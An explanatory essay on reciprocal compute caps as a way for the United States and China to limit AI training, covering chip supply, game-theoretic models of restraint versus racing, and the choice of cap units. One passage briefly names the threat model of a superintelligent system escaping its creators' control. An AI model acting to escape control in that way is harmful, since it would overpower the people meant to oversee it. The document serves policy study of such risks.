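# Reciprocal compute caps as a way to enforce limits on AI training between rival states

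## Why export controls lose force and what a mutual cap would put in their place

Under a reciprocal compute cap, rival states agree to the same limit on the computing used to train AI models, and the penalty for breaking the limit is that the other side stops observing it too. Most proposals focus on the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place. The United States already limits Chinese AI through export controls, which withhold advanced chips, and the machines for making them, from Chinese buyers. These controls do not require China's consent, but they work only while China depends on foreign supply, a dependence the Chinese government is working to end.

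### Training compute and the chips it needs

A developer trains a model by running a very large amount of data through it and adjusting its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a chip performs per second, so training compute relates to chip speed roughly as distance relates to speed.

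*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) to train its R1 model. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a yardstick for AI hardware, performs at most roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At half that rate, one H100 would need about 127 years to train R1, and 2,000 would need a little over three weeks. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

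Ordinary processors cannot replace AI chips. An AI chip joins a logic die, which does the arithmetic, to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply data fast enough to keep the logic die busy. The chips in a cluster also have to exchange results constantly, and when the memory or the links are too slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Because chips differ in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip with half the computing power of an H100 counts as one half. A large training run needs thousands of these expensive, specialised parts, which come from a concentrated supply chain. This makes it possible to withhold the chips and, as Scher and colleagues point out, practical to track them.

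### Two ways to enforce a limit

A state can hold a rival to a limit on AI training by denial or by reciprocity. Under denial, it withholds chips or chipmaking tools so that the rival can exceed the limit only slowly or not at all. Under reciprocity, both states observe the limit, and if one exceeds it, the other does too.

Threatening to cut off a rival's chips has more force when the rival imports more of its compute. A country that imports four fifths of its AI chips would lose most of its growth in compute, while one that imports a tenth would lose little. The second country's government may think a lead in AI well worth that loss. The threat also weakens with use, because a government that already withholds its best chips has less left to withhold when it discovers a breach, and every refusal gives the other country a further reason to build its own. Eric Xu, the head of Huawei, China's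 leading designer of AI chips, argues along these lines in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He says that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but their supply is assured, and that his compatriots do not accept a future in which outsiders decide what China may have.

Washington barred Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best, from China until December 2025, when President Trump agreed to sales to approved customers. The January 2026 licensing rule limited shipments to half the quantity that American customers bought for domestic use and came with a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing then declined to let most of the chips in. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several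 large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Threatening to cut off H200s puts little pressure on a government that turns most of them away. Chinese companies still want the chips, judging by what they pay. CNA cites an offer of more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Going without American chips is still a disadvantage for China, but Beijing appears willing to accept it.

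### How far China is from making its own

China remains a long way from chip independence. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the estimate. Much of Huawei's production also depends on foreign memory or on a weaker substitute for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

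| Ascend chip | Memory, on Epoch AI's estimate | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory that Chinese makers could supply | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents a year. A deliberately optimistic projection for 2030 assumes that eighteen times as many wafers go into Chinese HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates Huawei's computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, using deliberately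 high production figures for Huawei. The article argues for keeping export controls, and its estimates support that argument, but Epoch AI's more detailed model gives similar results.

Huawei's chips are also weaker. The 950DT has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's logic dies, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and China will probably not have its own before the 2030s. Memory is the tighter constraint for now. No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). At CXMT, the country's largest maker of working memory, reportedly only 20% to 30% of the newest HBM is usable, against about 70% at SK hynix in South Korea.

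Most reporting on Chinese HBM is anonymous, and sources disagree about the memory in Huawei's 950PR. Tom's Hardware and *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian report on Huawei's memory designs, describe it as HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to ordinary low-power memory, partly because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's output this year, so if Epoch AI is wrong, China's memory industry is further along than Epoch AI's estimates imply.

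SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also points to faster progress. It put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that this could produce tens of millions of logic dies a year if all of it went to Ascend. Export controls are thus weakening on logic before they weaken on memory. Xu says that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, but this probably tells us more about the market than about the chips, since Washington restricts Nvidia and Beijing favours Huawei. Xu also concedes that Huawei cannot meet demand even at home. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave a rougher judgement in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips.

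These comparisons with Nvidia bear on who would win an open race, but to break a cap, a state needs only enough chips to exceed it. The 240,000 Ascends with Chinese memory are equivalent to roughly 120,000 H100s, which on paper is already enough for a cluster of tens of thousands of H100s. In practice, software has been the obstacle. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and it went back to Nvidia. But software improves with use, and the lower the cap, the sooner a rival can break it with domestically made chips. Export controls may therefore fail to enforce a low cap years before China approaches Nvidia's output.

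### Four outcomes and two strategies

Reciprocity works because each side has something to lose. Suppose two bakers on the same street agree to close on Sundays. If both close, each gets a day off and neither loses customers to the other. If only one opens, she takes all the Sunday trade at the other's expense. If both open, they split the trade and neither gets a day off. Two states under a compute cap face similar outcomes.

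| Payoff | The bakers | The states |
|---|---|---|
| C | Both close | Both keep the cap |
| T | She opens, the other stays closed | It breaks out and nobody answers |
| R | Both open | Both race |
| S | She stays closed, the other opens | It waits while the other advances |

Suppose also that each baker ranks these T > C > R > S. On any single Sunday, she does better by opening, whatever the other does, although both would rather close together than open together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With no court to enforce the bargain, a baker will stay closed only if she expects to gain from it on later Sundays. Under tit-for-tat, she closes on the first Sunday and then copies what the other did the week before. Under grim trigger, she closes until the other opens, and then opens every Sunday after that.

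Export controls reduce T, the payoff from a breakout, which is a breach large enough to win a lead if the other side doesn't respond in time. A state without chips gains little from one. A reciprocal cap leaves T the same size but tries to shorten the time a state receives it. Once the other side matches the breach, the state that began it gets R, the payoff from a race, instead of C, the payoff from mutual restraint, for as long as the race lasts. The threat to match a breach therefore deters a rival only if it prefers C to R. A government that expects to win a race, or sees no great danger in one, loses nothing when the race begins.

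The cap also has to bind the leader. If the United States trained without limit while China kept to a ceiling, China would already be at S. The United States could not deter China from dropping the ceiling by threatening to race, because it would already be racing, and China would move up from S to R by dropping it. A cap that binds only the follower can be enforced by denial but not by reciprocity, because the leader has no restraint of its own to withdraw.

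Restraint by the leader alone does no better. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Most of the follower's early progress in the model comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer remain to spread as the gap closes. Gan's inputs are illustrative, not estimates. Still, on either figure, a leader that stops alone loses its lead within about a year.

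### From arms control to Plan A

The reasoning follows *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), in which the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin treated arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. Such states can share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants and in not paying for weapons that would only cancel each other out. Each side can observe a ceiling as long as the other does. The same logic lies behind treaties with mutual ceilings such as New START, the 2010 agreement on American and Russian nuclear weapons. Gan adds, from later work on international cooperation, that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few, and that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

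Proposals for AI have taken up the idea in several forms. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to large training runs. The most detailed account of how two rivals might reach such an agreement is "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its announcement, *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

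In Gan's outline of the plan, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race. Each declares its compute. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training runs take place only in audited clusters, and each side opens its research to the other. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds an early worldwide pause on new training runs after the declarations, probably under a rule that lets chips run existing models but not train new ones. Development later resumes under these controls until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts. Both countries then pause together until 2040.

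Plan A relies on more than the threat to race. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, explains in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that each country would regulate its own companies while the others could verify what they were doing. If the deal broke down, the compute built since the agreement would be destroyed. Each side could have a kill switch over the other's new data centres, or the data centres could be built in third countries, where an attack on them would be less likely to start a world war. In effect, each side would agree to let the other deny it compute, which export controls can no longer do, and a breakout would start from a smaller stock of compute. This makes the plan stronger than a mere promise to match the other side, but also harder to sign, since a government trying to free itself from foreign suppliers would have to let a rival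 hold a switch over its data centres.

The inspections in Plan A would help each side detect breaches. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring "cannot determine why either state should continue accepting the agreement" as technology, leaders and relative power change. He is right that detection alone doesn't give a state a reason to comply. Under a reciprocal cap, that reason has to come from the other side's restraint. A state keeps to the limit because it values its rival's compliance more than what it could gain by breaking the limit before the rival responds. The cap therefore depends on whether binding the leader gives enough reason to comply to a chip-independent rival, one that can build frontier-scale clusters without chips or tools that others control.

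## Checking that each side prefers restraint to a race

A state that breaks a reciprocal cap gains T − C in each period until the other side responds in kind. After that, it loses C − R in each period of the race. A treaty designer has to estimate how large each government thinks these two amounts are and how much weight it gives to later periods.

### How much weight the future needs

Gan gives an example with numerical payoffs. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and control over the strategic outcome is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race, while a country that advances alone takes all of it. A catastrophe reduces both values to zero. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances alone and 40% if both race. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

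| Payoff | Chance of no catastrophe × value, less cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These numbers are illustrative. Gan uses them for the final outcome of a single round of decisions, but here they represent what a government receives in each period. A period is the time one side can exceed the cap before the other responds.

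Write δ for the discount factor. A payoff of C now and in every later period is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Under grim trigger, a state that keeps the cap gets this sum. A state that breaks out gets T once and R in every later period, or T + δR/(1 − δ). Keeping the cap pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

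Tit-for-tat punishes less, because it lets the state that broke the cap make amends. That state can exceed the cap for one period and collect T, then wait at S for a period while the other side copies the breach, and then return to C. Keeping the cap beats this detour if C + δC is at least T + δS, or

δ ≥ (T − C)/(C − S) = 0.7/1.9 ≈ 0.37.

The state could also keep racing and receive R in every later period, as under grim trigger. Tit-for-tat therefore has to meet both conditions, and with these payoffs the detour is harder to deter than continued racing.

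*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI, uses the same grim-trigger formula in different notation. The threshold is 0.35 and the players' discount factor is 0.8, so cooperation can last. Mutual defection can also last, as it can in every repeated prisoner's dilemma. A discount factor above the threshold makes a cap possible, but two governments that each expect the other to race will still race.

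A threshold of 0.32 is low. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year has a discount factor of 0.9 when the other side answers within a year. On these payoffs, grim trigger would deter that government even if it could race unanswered for nearly eleven years. Hardly anyone worried about an AI race would believe this, because the formula gives every unanswered year the same value, while a lead of even a few years might decide the contest. Ordinary impatience is therefore unlikely to make a cap fail. The greater dangers are that a government doesn't much mind a race, or that it expects to win before its rival can respond.

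### What chip independence changes

A rival that imports its chips would be short of chips in a race, because the other side would cut off supplies once the cap collapsed. A rival that makes its own chips would not face this shortage, so its R is higher. Its C need not change, because the cap limits what it may train regardless of how many chips it can make.

Suppose R rises from 1.0 to 1.8. The grim-trigger threshold rises to 0.7/1.4 = 0.5, and each period of racing now lowers the rival's payoff by 0.7 instead of 1.5. For R to rise this much in Gan's formula, with the danger of a race unchanged, a government would need to expect about five sixths of the strategic control from a race instead of half. Smaller rises also raise the threshold and reduce the loss from racing, but by less.

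T is likely to rise as well, because a state with its own chip factories can build a bigger cluster for a breakout and keep expanding it. The table shows the discount factor each strategy needs when C stays at 2.5 and S at 0.6.

| The rival's position | T | R | C − R | Grim trigger needs | Tit-for-tat needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's payoffs | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Better placed to race | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
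| Larger breakout too | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Very large breakout | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.77 | No value is enough |
| Almost indifferent to a race | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Tit-for-tat fails once T exceeds 4.4, because T + S is then greater than 2C. However patient a state is, it does better by alternating between breaking the cap and taking the punishment than by complying. Grim trigger still works at that point, but it ends the agreement after a single breach.

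Matching can reduce a state's payoff by at most C − R per period, whatever strategy is used. As R approaches C, the discount factor required for grim trigger to work approaches 1, and once R reaches C the threat no longer deters. Gan cites the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane (1985) for the point that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large. In a reciprocal cap, the shared stake is the loss that both governments avoid by not racing, so it is small for a government that thinks a race would go well.

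A race can even look better than restraint in every period. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs per round are T = 2.4, R = 2, C = 1 and S = 0.6. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, because both players would rather race together than hold back together. But racing also carries a risk that builds up over the whole contest. Two players who always choose the safe option end with 59 each. Two who always choose the unsafe one end with 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they escape the accumulated risk. Racing is therefore worse than restraint only if that risk is above about 13%. With these payoffs, a government that put the risk at 5% would prefer a race to a cap.

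*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result for two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects risk. When the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste, both tend to speed up. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate during the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In all of these models, the strength of the threat of a race depends on what governments believe about the danger.

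### When one breakout could settle the contest

Matching punishes a breach only if there are later periods to punish it in. If both sides know which period is the last, each will break the cap in it, because the other can't respond afterwards. Neither side then has future restraint to preserve by complying in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A pause with a fixed end date has this weakness if both governments expect an open race afterwards. Plan A's long pause ends in 2040, so compliance in 2039 would depend on what the two countries expected to happen next.

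A breakout can also create a last round of its own. Suppose that with probability w it settles the contest for good before the other side can answer, and that the winner then receives T in every later period. With probability 1 − w, the other side answers in time and both race. A state that breaks out can then expect

T + δ[wT + (1 − w)R]/(1 − δ).

Setting this against C/(1 − δ) gives the new condition for grim trigger:

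δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The chance of a decisive win thus has the same effect as impatience. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 that gives its breakout an even chance of being decisive will act as if its discount factor were 0.45. It will then keep to the cap when R is 1.0, but not when R is 1.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, grim trigger can sustain the cap if the chance of a decisive victory is at most 65% on Gan's payoffs, 44% when R rises to 1.8, and 24% when T also rises to 4.0. If a breakout is certain to be decisive, no amount of patience will keep a government to the cap. In Gan's own model, any breakout discovered too late is final.

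This chance will probably change during an agreement. A secret training run slightly above today's frontier would give a state better software and some military advantages, which its rival could copy or counter. The rival might not be able to do so if the run produced superintelligence. A cap that both sides have kept for years could therefore fail just as the technology it is meant to hold back becomes feasible, even if neither government has become less trustworthy.

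Analysts disagree about how decisive a breakout could be. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere with it. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that the other state could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. A government that doubts either condition would be met should consider a breakout unlikely to settle the contest.

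War games offer weak evidence. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, leaving several winners. When one bloc did pull ahead, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Both patterns make a clean victory less likely, and a government that expected an attack would also put a lower value on T. But the lessons are based on three facilitators' memories of how players behaved, and players risk nothing by starting a war.

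### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

So far T has been larger than C: each side would break the cap if it could do so unanswered. Katzke and Futerman reject this for superintelligence. They argue that a state which knew its rival was holding back would hold back too. Game theorists call such a situation a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. A hunter leaves the stag only if he expects the other to leave. In the letters used here, Katzke and Futerman's example has C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. (Their printed table has the two uneven outcomes the other way round, which contradicts the text.)

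They argue that the stronger the case for racing is, the more dangerous a race would be. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. A rival about to lose would then have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. A system able to overpower the armies of great powers would also threaten its own creator if it escaped control, and a race would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even under control, it would give whoever ran it enough power to overturn a democracy from within.

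In a trust dilemma, a state complies if it is confident enough that the other side is complying. Let q be the probability it gives to this. Restraint pays if qC + (1 − q)S is at least qT + (1 − q)R, which means

q ≥ (R − S)/[(C − T) + (R − S)].

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, q has to be only 1/9, or about 11%. This fits their view that inspections could be far from perfect and that states would need little enforcement, because the danger of conflict may be "enforcement enough". But q can be this low only because their example puts mutual restraint (C) 8 points above an unanswered breakout (T). Katzke and Futerman say that the confidence needed falls as mutual restraint becomes better relative to a mutual race. That is true only if restraint also becomes better relative to an unanswered breakout. If C and T rise by the same amount, a race becomes worse relative to restraint, but each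 side still needs the same confidence in the other.

Under Gan's payoff formula, with the other inputs unchanged, T falls below C once a government believes that a lone breakout carries more than a 34% chance of catastrophe. The first row of the next table keeps Gan's figures. The other rows assume that a race between two countries is as dangerous as a breakout by one.

| Chance of catastrophe | Situation | Confidence in the other side needed |
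|---|---|---|
| 20% alone, 40% if both race | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough in a single round |
| 40% | Trust dilemma | 67% |
| 50% | Trust dilemma | 33% |
| 60% | Trust dilemma | 13% |

A government that barely prefers restraint to a race still needs to be almost sure that its rival will hold back too. Reassurance becomes as easy as Katzke and Futerman describe only if the government is much more pessimistic about AI.

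What governments believe victory is worth matters as much, because a trust dilemma requires them to fear being overtaken without valuing victory enough to risk catastrophe for it. At a 40% chance of catastrophe, Gan's formula gives a trust dilemma if control is worth between 2 and 6 times as much as survival. Above 6, sole control is attractive enough to justify the risk, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Below 2, a government would rather wait even if its rival advanced, because it would lose little by coming second.

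Katzke and Futerman build this into their argument by assuming that states seek survival rather than dominance, a view known as defensive realism. But some governments may want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman themselves cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". A state with this aim would value a breakout for the superiority it could bring, as well as for safety.

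They also give an example in which fear alone is enough to start a race. The United States is close to superintelligence and thinks that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. An agreement would change this decision only if it brought the perceived chance of a Chinese project below 10%. In this case, a credible limit on the rival is more useful than any threat to punish it.

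Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad catastrophe has to look. Two states choose once whether to race, with a 15% risk that the winner's system causes a catastrophe, or to pause and remove that risk. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. Catastrophe is worth −L. For two equally capable states, pausing is the best answer to a pause if

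L ≥ 0.5W(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.15 − 1,

where σ measures how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. A second threshold, about 8.9, marks where a state would pause even if its rival raced. Between the two lies the trust dilemma. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 both pause without any agreement.

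The follower is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader's head start gives it an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. With the same W and σ, the follower will match the leader's pause only if L is at least 3.6. If L is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to overtake it, an outcome the paper calls subversion. An American government that preferred restraint therefore could not infer that a Chinese government with the same fears would prefer it too.

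Roussel and colleagues' model is less favourable to restraint than *The Manhattan Trap* because one state still wins after a pause, only more safely. If the winner takes everything and a government thinks catastrophe is no worse than defeat, L is 0 and that government races. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume instead that neither state falls under the other's power if both show restraint. An agreement that protects both sides from defeat is therefore easier to hold than one that only delays one side's defeat.

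Designers of a cap are safer assuming that the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. If the governments actually face a trust dilemma, the threat to match does little harm, and the inspections that support it also provide the reassurance they need. A treaty that wrongly assumes a trust dilemma will have weak enforcement against a state that wants to break out. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' war games, players had trouble trusting agreements to slow down, and deception was common even after they had signed.

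### Pacing under the threat of a race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) accounts for how capability and danger build up over time, which models with single rounds or fixed periods leave out. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, never falls as the firm gets further above that level. The two firms can avoid all danger by pacing, which means advancing together at the speed of safety research.

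Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance equally. The effective hazard measures the danger of a race. It is the constant hazard rate at which racing from the safety level would be worth the same as under the true, changing risk.

The first theorem compares this effective hazard with two cutoffs. The lower one is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. The upper one is (1 − g)α, the extra growth a firm gets from racing if its rival's path stays the same.

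| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing cannot |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing at all times cannot |

These results cover strategies that depend only on where the two firms and safety research currently stand. In the lowest range, a firm that races gets at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does. That value exceeds the value of pacing, so no promise to slow down can keep the firm from racing. In the highest range, a firm facing a rival that always races would still gain by slowing down for a while, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the lead it gives up.

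The middle range resembles a trust dilemma. In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. One firm starts slightly ahead, right at the safety level. If it expects the other to pace after catching up, it slows down, lets the other draw level, and both stay safe. If it expects the other to race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to start a permanent race that both firms would rather avoid.

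Faster safety research, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, a race can remain stable no matter how close safety research comes to the maximum speed. Better safety research can therefore make an agreement easier to keep, but the two sides may still need one.

The model's Proposition 3 comes closest to a reciprocal cap. It covers a wider range of profit functions and lets strategies depend on everything the firms have done before. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, two firms that start level at the safety line can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each values pacing at least as much as racing at every level of capability they will pass through. They can do this with a grim trigger strategy, in which both pace until one departs from the path and then both race permanently. The limit on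 the hazard ensures that a firm would carry out the threat to race, which it might not do if the race became too dangerous.

This condition compares only restraint and the race, leaving out T, because each firm can see and respond to the other's speed immediately, so neither can race ahead unanswered. The repeated game gives the same result as its periods become shorter. The discount factor approaches 1 and eventually exceeds the threshold for sustaining restraint, which is below 1 whenever C exceeds R. If a firm takes time to notice that the other has sped up, the temptation returns, as Fudenberg and Koh show in a separate result on hidden development.

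Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms and say only that their results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China. They assume that disaster harms a firm only by ending its profits. A government that also counted lost lives would have more reason to pace. Governments may also care more than firms about relative position, which would bring β closer to α. The lower cutoff would then approach zero, because two states gain little from a joint race if each cancels out the other's gains. Intense rivalry can therefore strengthen the case for a cap when breaches are visible, although it also makes a hidden lead more valuable.

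### What the two governments appear to believe

None of these models measures what Washington or Beijing expects from a race. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite surveys, open letters by researchers, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In one poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe. But most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and it shows that people are worried without showing that they would give up a lead. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and published the poll.

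*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that, so far, only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. It warns that by drawing Beijing into one, the United States could lose the race, set off a conflict that might turn nuclear, or see AI itself win. If this reading of Beijing is right, the Chinese government may not be very tempted to break out. But a government that does not expect superintelligence may not fear a race to it either, which would leave C − R small. Beijing might then sign a cap while it required little sacrifice and drop it once it required more, and the threat of an American race might do little to prevent that.

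## Choosing what to cap and at what level

Two governments have to agree on what a breach is before they can match each other's breaches. They need a unit that both can count, and a level at which each still has more to lose from a race than from restraint. The cap has to limit something that goes into making a model, although a limit on what AI systems can do would fit the purpose best. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, as Scher and colleagues point out, and by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model already exists.

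### Four possible units

A cap can limit the FLOP in each training run, the number of AI chips a country owns, the number it uses for training at any one time, or the electricity its data centres draw.

| Unit | What it restrains | What it leaves free | How clearly a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | The largest models | Running finished models; any number of smaller runs | Only to someone who can check what the chips have been doing |
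| Chips owned | All AI work | How the owner divides chips between uses | Clearly for large clusters, poorly for small hidden ones |
| Chips in use for training | The pace of all training, including experiments | Running finished models; slow runs on few chips | Only with monitoring inside the data centre |
| Power | All large data centres | Gains from more efficient chips | Large sites are visible, but their purpose may not be |

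Most people and companies use AI only through inference, which means running a finished model, so a cap that leaves inference unrestricted burdens each side much less. But using more compute during inference also improves a model's output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer can therefore get better output from a model trained under the cap without training it further.

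Reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate training from inference. The model attempts many tasks, which is inference, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeeded, which is training. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run, but a treaty would also have to state whether the compute used for the attempts counts towards the cap. If it doesn't, a developer can do much of the work outside the cap.

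In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of the compute. A limit on each training run doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. Developers could also avoid the limit by splitting a long run into shorter ones, each starting where the last stopped, unless the limit applies to the total training a model has received.

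A ceiling on chips narrows all these gaps because all these methods need chips. It also limits hospitals and businesses that only want to run existing models. A ceiling on only the chips used for training would spare them, but the same chip can train models or run them, so inspectors would have to know how it was being used. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables as a partial solution, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than inference does. Slow cables would probably not stop a country from using its inference chips to generate the attempts that reinforcement learning trains on.

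Power is the least precise unit. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), but a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant can draw as much. A power cap would also favour the side with the more efficient chips, which for now is probably the United States.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical limits. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

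| Proposal | Ban on training above | Monitoring or licences above | Ban on processing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

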